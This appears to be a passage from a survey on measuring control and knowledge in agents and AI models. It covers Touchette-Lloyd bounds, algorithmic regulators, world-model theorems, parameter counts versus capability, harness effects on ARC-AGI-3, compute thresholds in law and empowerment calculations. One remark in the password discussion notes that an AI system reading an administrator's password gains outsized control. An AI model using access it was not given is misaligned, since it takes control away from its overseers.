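The password doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, as a version that fits their theorem shows. In this version, a memory holds a million random bits, and anyone who enters the right 50-bit password can overwrite them with zeros. A policy that has read the password removes a million bits of entropy with only 50 bits of information. But B is also a million bits, because it covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is always the same, and for each of those a blind policy with that password built in can erase the memory. The theorem therefore permits the whole reduction without any information, so someone who sees the memory erased can't use the theorem to prove that the policy read any of the password.

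The inequality would be false if it compared a policy with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution, though that comparison would be more natural. In the harsher guessing game, suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability, neither of them 00000. A player who sees the string reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. The best blind player guesses wrong half the time and ends with an entropy of about 3.48 bits, an increase of 2.48. One bit of information therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits. *Proof Explained* uses the same game to explain why B has to cover all starting distributions.

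A small amount of knowledge can control a large part of the world if the world already contains something like a lock. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* reaches this conclusion for a simplified world made of a single tape of bits, and raises the question of whether such locks could arise under natural laws. People do build them, and password systems are one example. An AI system that reads an administrator's password gains far more control than the length of the password would suggest.

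### Control towards a goal

Touchette and Lloyd's measure also rewards any narrow outcome, wanted or not. A generalisation from August 2026 instead starts from a goal, which is a target distribution of outcomes for each state of the world. It measures how far the actual outcomes are from the target with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(g‖p) = Σ g(y) log₂ (g(y)/p(y))

Here g is the target distribution and p is the actual one. The divergence is zero when they match and grows as p gives less probability to the outcomes that g requires. A policy's loss is its average divergence over the states of the world. Let L* be the lowest loss of any blind policy. Unlike B, L* uses the actual distribution of states.

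For a policy that meets its goal perfectly, the theorem is simply

I(X;A) ≥ L*

The proof compares the policy with a blurred copy that takes each action as often overall as the original does but ignores the state. The blurred policy is blind, so its loss is at least L*. The average divergence between the two policies' choices of actions is I(X;A). Both policies act on the same world, and passing two distributions through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence between their outcomes is at most I(X;A). Since the original policy's outcomes match the goal, this divergence is also the blurred policy's loss. L* is therefore at most I(X;A).

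Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone has to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. Staying at home counts as failure. The best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It succeeds with probability ½ in either weather, so its loss is 1 bit. A policy that always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. It does, because anyone who sees whether the person has taken an umbrella can tell whether it is raining.

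The Touchette-Lloyd theorem does not show that a policy needs any information about the weather in this example. The weather has 1 bit of entropy, and staying at home every day makes failure certain, so the outcome has zero entropy. B, the largest entropy reduction possible without observing the weather, is therefore 1 bit, and a perfect policy reduces entropy by no more than that.

For imperfect policies, the new bound has a correction term, which is zero only when the policy meets its goal exactly. If the person succeeds 99% of the time in either weather, the bound still implies that they have some information about the weather. A direct calculation gives a minimum of 0.92 bits. The proofs for the generalisation were developed with heavy use of AI models, so the bound for imperfect policies should be treated with more caution than the perfect case, which can be checked in a few lines.

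### The algorithmic regulator

All these theorems need a probability distribution over states, so they can't be applied to a single run of a single machine. Ruffini replaces entropy with description length to get around this. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps, where N is known. Let x be the world's output with the regulator connected, and y its output when the regulator sends only zeros. The complexity gap is

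Δ = K(y) − K(x)

and the regulator is a good one if Δ is positive. A working thermostat, for instance, makes the temperature rise and fall in a regular pattern that compresses well, while an unheated room follows the weather.

Ruffini contrasts this with the more demanding internal model principle from control theory. According to that principle, a controller that exactly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. A simple on-off thermostat contains no such copy and never holds the temperature exactly constant, but it still produces a positive gap.

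To measure what the regulator and the world have in common, Ruffini uses algorithmic mutual information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

This is the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together. Apart from a small error term, it equals K(W) − K(W|R), the amount by which knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world.

The theorem gives each pair of programs a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of its joint description, as in Solomonoff induction. After someone observes x, the probability of a pair that produces x is roughly 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)). Since W with a silent regulator produces y, K(W) must be at least K(y), up to a constant. Substituting this and the definition of M gives

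P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

for some constant C. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information, and presents this as a precise form of the claim that a regulator contains a model of its world.

We can test this with a regulator that only switches the world off. Suppose the world prints a fixed, patternless string of a million bits, one per step, but prints only zeros if it receives a stop signal at the start. The regulator sends that signal, and its program might be 20 bits long. M can't be much larger than 20 bits, because a program can't share more information than it contains. K(y) is about a million bits and K(x) is tiny, so the gap is about a million bits. By Ruffini's definition this is an excellent regulator, although its program contains almost no information about the string it suppresses.

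The theorem gives this pair a tiny probability, at most about 2^(20 − 1,000,000). The improbability comes from the world, since any particular patternless string of a million bits is that improbable. Suppose the same world also flips a bit whenever the regulator sends a 1, and a second regulator stores the whole string and cancels it bit by bit. M is now about a million, so the bound barely limits this pair's probability. The actual probability depends on K(W,R), which is still about a million bits, so this pair is about as improbable as the first.

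This isn't visible in the bound because Ruffini drops a factor of 2^(−K(R)) to simplify the formula. M cannot exceed K(R) by more than a constant, so with that factor restored, the upper limit is at most about 2^(−Δ) for every pair, however much the regulator knows.

Ruffini also infers that M is very probably at most a few bits below Δ. This doesn't follow from a bound on individual pairs, and the off switch is a counterexample. There are about 2^1,000,000 patternless strings that such a world could print, and each of these worlds, paired with the off switch, has a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000). Together they make up a share of the total probability that doesn't shrink as the strings get longer. A large gap is therefore compatible with a regulator that contains little information about the world.

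If two pairs of a world and a regulator produce the same output, and their worlds and regulators have the same individual description lengths, the pair that shares more information is more probable. To learn what a particular regulator knows, one has to compare it with the best blind regulator, not with no regulator at all. Touchette and Lloyd's B allows this comparison. The off switch is a blind policy, so its effect is part of B and doesn't count as evidence of knowledge.

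### Competence at many goals

An off switch is useful for almost nothing except turning a system off. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can achieve many different goals must have much more information about its world than an off switch does, and that an experimenter can recover this information from the agent's policy.

The agent receives a goal and the history so far, then chooses an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change,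 and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise its actions.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two bets. Suppose the four-button robot's button A now opens the door with an unknown probability P, after which the door closes again. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways: press the button 100 times and have the door open at most r times, or press it 100 times and have the door open more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of the two. A competent robot chooses the more likely one, so as the experimenter raises r from 0 to 100, the robot switches from "more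 than r" to "at most r" when r is near 100·P. If it switches at 70, the experimenter can infer that P is about 0.7 without watching the door.

An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are almost equally good, which makes the switching point less precise. If P is ½ and the failure rate is 10%, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error at depth 1,001 is at most 0.071. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 101 with a 10% failure rate is 0.0047, almost five times P, so the agent could be very wrong about the event and still meet the conditions.

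The result depends on the agent having long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from its policy. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would predict for more reliable agents. These results are encouraging, but 20 states is tiny, and the authors leave scaling the method to future work.

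*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, allowing the agent to randomise and to see only part of the state. For randomising agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle only goals with two alternative sequences, rather than every goal of a given depth.

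Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model of the world, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model recovered from the policy may also omit causal relations. If two features of the world always change together, an agent can pursue goals well without its policy showing which one causes the other. Richens and Everitt had already shown that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in the environment itself.

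The theorem's recovery procedure is a fixed program that takes the policy as input. Given the lists of states and actions and the depth n, the recovered model's description length is therefore at most the policy's plus a constant. A generally competent policy can be short if the world's transition probabilities follow from a few simple rules, but if they are arbitrary, it must be long enough to contain them to the accuracy that the theorem guarantees. This also applies to a short program that learns, because it meets the competence condition only once its memory holds enough experience.

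## Does the size of a real AI model predict what it can do?

The size of a real AI model is a fairly good guide to how many facts it has stored, but a much poorer guide to how well it performs a task. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size usually means the number of parameters.

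### From parameter count to description length

If a model has 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, its parameter file is 112 billion bits long, or 14 gigabytes. The file and a short program that runs it specify the model completely, so the model's description length is at most their combined length. The description length may be far less if a shorter program can generate the same parameters.

Another way to describe a trained model is to describe how to train it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model and the same training program. Alice has a set of training examples, each with an input and a correct label, while Bob has only the inputs. To give Bob her trained model, Alice sends him the labels one at a time instead of the model's parameters.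 They encode each label using the current model's predictions, so a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability near 1 takes almost none. After each label, both train on that example in the same way, so Bob ends up with exactly Alice's model. This method is called prequential coding.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applies prequential coding to MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Writing out the labels directly takes about 199,000 bits, but the prequential code needs only about 4,100. Anyone who has the images and the training program can therefore use those bits to rebuild a network that correctly recognises 99.5% of new digits.

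This route is less helpful for a large language model, because the receiver doesn't already have the training text. One recent model has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 32 gigabytes, but its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Even at one bit per token, the text would take up almost 2 terabytes, so the parameters are the shorter description. More elaborate codes might do better. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes one in which the training examples come from a teacher model that stays close to the student, so the student predicts each example better. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the estimate from this code, so a model's measured length depends heavily on the method.

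### How much a parameter stores

Researchers can measure memorisation more directly by training a model on random data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can't compress them by generalising. If the trained model's predictions can compress a sequence to 104 bits, the model must have stored the other 600.

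Morris and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising, at around 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They then repeated the experiment with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16. The average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional bits in the file stored nothing.

This also gives a lower bound on the description length of these networks. If a network stores 20 million random bits, no description of it can be much shorter than 20 million bits, because otherwise the description could be used to compress random data. A network trained on ordinary text has the same capacity, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to it, because what it has learned may be much more compressible than random data.

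Other estimates of storage are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter when it is trained on made-up facts that each appear 1,000 times. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which is more than the paper's estimate of the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits doesn't change the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduces it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

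*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. One adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter, but it stored the most when trained on the largest dataset, so its true capacity may be greater. All these figures are lower bounds, because longer or better training might increase the amount stored.

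### What size predicts well

If facts take up space, a model that stores more of them should have more parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tests this with 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Answering the hardest requires details such as the field and a verifiable work of a little-cited computer scientist. Across 93 models with public sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count explains 91% of the variation in accuracy.

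Li uses this relationship to estimate the undisclosed sizes of some models, but the estimates are rough, with a 90% prediction interval running from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Li also discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which may make the relationship look less noisy than it is.

Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, depend on more than factual recall. Scores on them closely track how well a model compresses text using Alice and Bob's rule. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95 between average scores and bits per character, so models that needed fewer bits generally scored higher. For programming, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a logarithmic relationship in *Is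 Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, with each halving of the bits per character adding the same number of points, whatever the model's starting point.

These studies measure the length of the text given the model, which is different from the length of the model. A huge, badly trained model compresses text badly. Size matters because, with the same training method, larger models usually predict better. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe this with a standard formula for the average cost L, which here is the cost of encoding the right answers to test questions:

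L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four numbers come from fitting the formula to a series of models. Adding parameters reduces only the first term, so it eventually stops helping unless the training data grows too. The fitted numbers are specific to one kind of model and one kind of data. A better training method gives a different curve, so a small model trained with it can beat a large model trained with the old method.

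### Smaller models catch up

Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They trained reference models with up to 0.8 billion parameters and used them, along with existing models, to estimate how performance depends on size. They could then calculate any other model's effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. If a 2-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

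Among 29 openly available models tested on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. With about 35% of the parameters, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B, released four months earlier. The exact rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models, as the authors acknowledge. It also relies on extending a curve fitted to very small models to much larger ones. Training data that resembles the benchmarks would raise a model's density too.

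Li argues that this trend applies to skills such as reasoning but not to facts. A better training method may teach a model to do arithmetic with fewer parameters, but it can't help the model deduce the year an obscure museum was founded. If factual recall followed the density trend, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. In 100 models with known release dates, it rose by only 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The finding comes from a single-author preprint, but it would explain why size can predict knowledge well and other abilities poorly.

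Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is another common measure of size. It is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used far more training compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, even though it performed better on many useful tasks.

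Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, attributes the change to post-training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

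These figures are rough, and OpenAI hasn't published its own. They also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and it expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. So compute still matters, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two models trained in different ways is more capable.

### One model, two scores

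The same model can perform very differently depending on its harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and its scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with humans. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model on two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

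| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter harness than at the highest with the Standard harness. Its parameters were the same throughout. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

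OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its developers turned on two settings, one that retains its reasoning and one that condenses the conversation. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

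Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, because the Standard harness lets people compare models from different companies, while the other harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

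### How much has to be added to a model?

Turning on two settings adds almost nothing to the description length of a system. This suggests a more useful measurement than total size, which is how many bits someone has to add to an existing model before it performs a task well. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define this as

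C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : P scores at least δ on task T, given θ }

Here θ is the model's parameters, P is a program that can use them, and δ is the required score. This is the conditional description length from the first section, except that the program must perform a task instead of printing a particular string. Without θ, the same definition gives C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task on its own. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task.

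Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs that work. A program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of extra parameters. Its length includes all of these and the code, but not the standard Python libraries or the original model.

On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the score of a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

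The same experiments show that the number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of what a model can do. With a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best score rose to 67.6% with the same number of parameters, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect on the score, so post-training had moved most of the necessary information into the model. The developers had included GSM8K training data in the post-training, which may explain part of the change.

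All these lengths are upper bounds, and some may be very loose. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed 50 billion bits to reach its best pre-trained performance on GSM8K. That is about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter, and a better search might find a far shorter program. The other half of the comparison, C(T_δ), is even harder to estimate because it requires finding a short program that solves the task without any model. The measure also ignores the compute and data needed to find a program, which may be a great deal even for a very short prompt or adapter.

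*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts parameters instead of bits. It trains only a few randomly chosen parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, in which training on the task can change every parameter. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits, plus a short random seed that identifies which parameters were trained.

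A short addition may reveal an ability that the model already had, or it may teach a new one that happens to be simple. Donoway and colleagues try to separate the two with excess description length, which is the number of bits Alice sends minus the number the final model would need for the same number of new labels:

EDL = Σ ℓ(i) − n · L_test

Here ℓ(i) is the number of bits the ith label takes when Alice sends it, n is the number of labels, and L_test is the average number of bits a new label takes with the final model. The subtraction removes the part that is still unpredictable after training, leaving the bits from which the model learned something general.

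Suppose a model has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It guesses on the first 100, so Alice needs 1 bit to send each answer. By then it has learned the rule, and each remaining answer takes 0.1 bits. Alice sends 100 + 90 = 190 bits in total. With the trained model, 1,000 new answers would take 100 bits, so the excess is 90 bits. If the model already knew the rule and needed only five examples to learn how to format its answers, the excess would be 4.5 bits. If the answers were coin tosses, each would take 1 bit before and after training, and the excess would be zero.

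*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to real models and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a comparable new one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. The paper also reports controlled experiments that check whether the difference depends on what the model knew beforehand. These are needed because a simple rule takes little information to teach, even to a model that has never seen it, so a small excess alone doesn't prove that an ability was already there.

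### Size thresholds in law

Legislators mostly use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. By the formula 6 × N × D, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, well below the threshold. A 120-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would just exceed it.

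A provider whose model passes the threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can contest this presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII. Three criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. Others concern what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two are its number of registered end-users and its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access. The criteria about tools and users describe a model's position in the world more than the model itself.

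California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 figure.

Training compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and a regulator can check the figure against records of chip use without running any experiments. It also doesn't depend on the harness or settings used to test the model, whereas a company could easily test a model in a way that makes it look weak.

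The main argument against compute as a measure is that the same number of operations produces more capability every year. If density really doubles every 3.3 months, the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score falls tenfold in about 11 months, and so does the compute if the amount of training data stays the same. A model well below the compute threshold could then match one that was above it a year earlier. GPT-5 shows that this can happen at the frontier too, since a developer can switch to a more efficient training method.

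It can also be unclear which operations to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, generating synthetic data counts, but it's unclear whether training the larger model does too. And a threshold based on training compute doesn't reflect a better harness or a 500-byte prompt added after release.

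These objections are strong if the threshold is meant to measure capability, but weaker if it only determines which models to examine first. The EU's approach is safer for that purpose because the Commission can still designate a small model that turns out to be unusually capable or widely used. California's definition doesn't allow for this. The Commission can also change the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. Both face a trade-off, though, because raising a threshold exempts more of the small models that keep improving, while lowering it includes more large models that are no longer especially capable.

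## What does empowerment measure, and how is it calculated?

A model's empowerment, unlike its size, depends on what its actions can change from its current state. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of different futures the model could choose between, reduced when its actions don't reliably produce the future it chooses.

### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. If A is an agent's next action and S is the sensor reading that follows, the one-step empowerment is

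E = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

where p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. This is the capacity of the channel from actions to readings. To calculate it, we only need to know how probable each reading is after each action.

Many actions take more than one step to have much effect, so there is also an n-step form:

E_n(r) = max over p(a₁,…,a_n) of I(A₁,…,A_n ; S_n | r)

Here r is the state of the world at the start, and S_n is the sensor reading after the nth action. The formula treats a sequence of actions as a single action. The agent fixes the sequence in advance and ignores its sensors until the end, which engineers call open-loop control.

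If every action has a definite outcome, E_n is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can reach in n steps. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of ten by ten squares. An agent can step in four directions or stay put, and it senses only its own position. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but many end in the same square. The five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most cramped squares to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares) in the best connected ones.

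The four-button robot can produce three results with one press, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information reaches this value if the robot opens the door, turns on the light and does nothing each a third of the time. If the robot is equally likely to press any button, the door opens half the time, because two of the buttons open it, and the mutual information is only 1.5 bits.

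Noise reduces empowerment. A two-position switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten provides about 0.53 bits instead of 1, because knowing the switch's position still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result. Empowerment also depends on how the switch fails. If it fails to turn the lamp on one time in ten but never turns it on by mistake, the empowerment is about 0.76 bits. If a warning light comes on in place of the usual result one time in ten, it is 0.9 bits.

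Empowerment also varies with the starting state. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, calculate it for a simulated taxi on a small grid. It is generally higher in the centre than in the corners, but it also rises near a waiting passenger, because the "pick up" action has an effect there.

However, the agent may not know which state it is in, and this can lower its empowerment. Suppose a door has one button for opening and one for closing, and there is an even chance that an electrician has swapped the wires. Someone who knows the wiring can choose whether the door ends up open or closed, so their empowerment is 1 bit. For someone who doesn't know it, both buttons leave the door open with probability ½, so their empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues report the general result that empowerment calculated without knowing the state is never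 higher than the average over known states, and that partial knowledge gives a value between the two. Anyone who quotes an empowerment figure therefore has to specify whose knowledge it assumes.

### Why take the maximum?

Jung and colleagues show that assuming an agent chooses all its actions equally often, though it simplifies the calculation, can underestimate empowerment. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it picks actions uniformly, it reaches the second state only once in a hundred tries on average, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. But the agent can choose either outcome, so the capacity is exactly 1 bit. Adding a thousand more actions that lead to the first state would push the uniform figure even closer to zero, although the agent could still reach both states.

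The same problem arises with longer horizons. Jung and colleagues give an example with two actions and three states, one of which is a dead end. The table shows the effective number of outcomes for the other two states (2 raised to the number of bits).

| Steps | State 1, uniform | State 1, maximum | State 2, uniform | State 2, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.17 | 1.75 | 2 |
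| 3 | 1.81 | 2.10 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 2.05 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 2 |

From state 2, most of the 32 five-step sequences lead to the dead end, so an agent that chooses among them uniformly seems to have hardly any influence. These duplicates don't affect the maximum, which still reflects two distinct outcomes. Looking further ahead doesn't always increase empowerment. In the table, empowerment from state 1 peaks at two steps and then declines.

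The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to calculate how much information the channel could carry, much as an engineer might test a telephone line with random signals that no caller would send. They don't describe how the agent behaves, since a four-button robot that followed them would just press buttons at random.

### Agents that react to what they see

Most agents adjust their actions after seeing the results of earlier ones. Mutual information over a whole exchange then includes the world's influence on the agent as well as the agent's influence on the world. Suppose a weather station announces every morning whether it rained the day before, and each day is rainy or dry with equal probability, independently of the others. Over 30 days, the announcements and the weather share 29 bits of mutual information, even though the announcements have no effect on the weather.

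Directed information, which Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions:

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁,…,A_i ; O_i | O₁,…,O_(i−1))

Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. For the weather station, every term is zero. Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the largest value of this sum over all policies, including policies that react to observations.

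The door with the uncertain wiring shows the difference. If a robot has to choose both presses in advance, the door is equally likely to end up open or closed whatever it chooses, so its open-loop empowerment over the door's final position is zero. If it can watch what the first press does, it learns the wiring and can then leave the door open or closed as it chooses, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues mention another example, from Capdepuy, in which feedback increases empowerment, but in 2013 they expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. That expectation seems doubtful for any agent that starts out knowing little about its surroundings.

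Abel and colleagues extend directed information to separate windows of time, so it can measure how much an agent's actions this week affect its observations next month. Their version takes everything before the windows as given. This keeps an earlier event that affected both the actions and the observations from being mistaken for the agent's influence.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When there are only a few actions, the standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with any probabilities that give every action a chance, usually equal ones. For each action a, it calculates

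d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂( p(s|a) / p(s) )

where the sum runs over all readings s, and p(s) is the overall probability of s under the current action probabilities. An action has a large d(a) if it leads to readings that the other actions rarely produce. The algorithm then makes such actions more probable:

new p(a) = p(a) · 2^d(a) / z

where z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It repeats both steps until the average of d(a), which is the current mutual information, stops rising.

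For the four-button robot, the calculation takes only one round. With equal probabilities, d is 1 for buttons A and B and 2 for C and D. The update doubles the weight of A and B and quadruples that of C and D. After rescaling, A and B have a probability of 1/6 each, and C and D have 1/3 each. The average of d has risen from 1.5 to 1.58 bits, and d is now the same for every button, so no further change to the probabilities would raise the average.

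Stopping the algorithm early gives a result that is too low, because no choice of action probabilities can give a value above the maximum. The largest d(a) is an upper limit, so at every stage the true value lies between the average d(a) and the largest. In the example, it lies between 1.5 and 2 bits before the first update.

These limits assume that the probabilities p(s|a) are correct. If they are estimated from data, the calculated empowerment can be much too high. Salge and colleagues warn that when there are many possible readings and few samples, each action may appear to lead to a different outcome, which gives the maximum value in every state. A model that hasn't learned the dynamics well can also make the result too low, because the calculation treats the model's uncertainty as noise.

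The other obstacle is the number of action sequences. With five actions and ten steps, there are almost 10 million. Jung and colleagues handle continuous readings by randomly sampling each sequence's outcomes, and the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. For 10 million sequences, each round takes about 10¹⁴ operations multiplied by the number of samples per sequence.

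For worlds without noise, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, save time by trying only a sample of the action sequences. Sampling can miss reachable outcomes but can't add unreachable ones, so the empowerment estimate is either exact or too low.

### Linear systems and water-filling

If actions and sensor readings are continuous quantities, such as a motor's force and a cart's position, a system without noise has infinite empowerment. An agent could encode any amount of information in the decimal places of a single push, and a perfect sensor could recover it. Empowerment is finite only if the system has noise and the actions are limited in some way.

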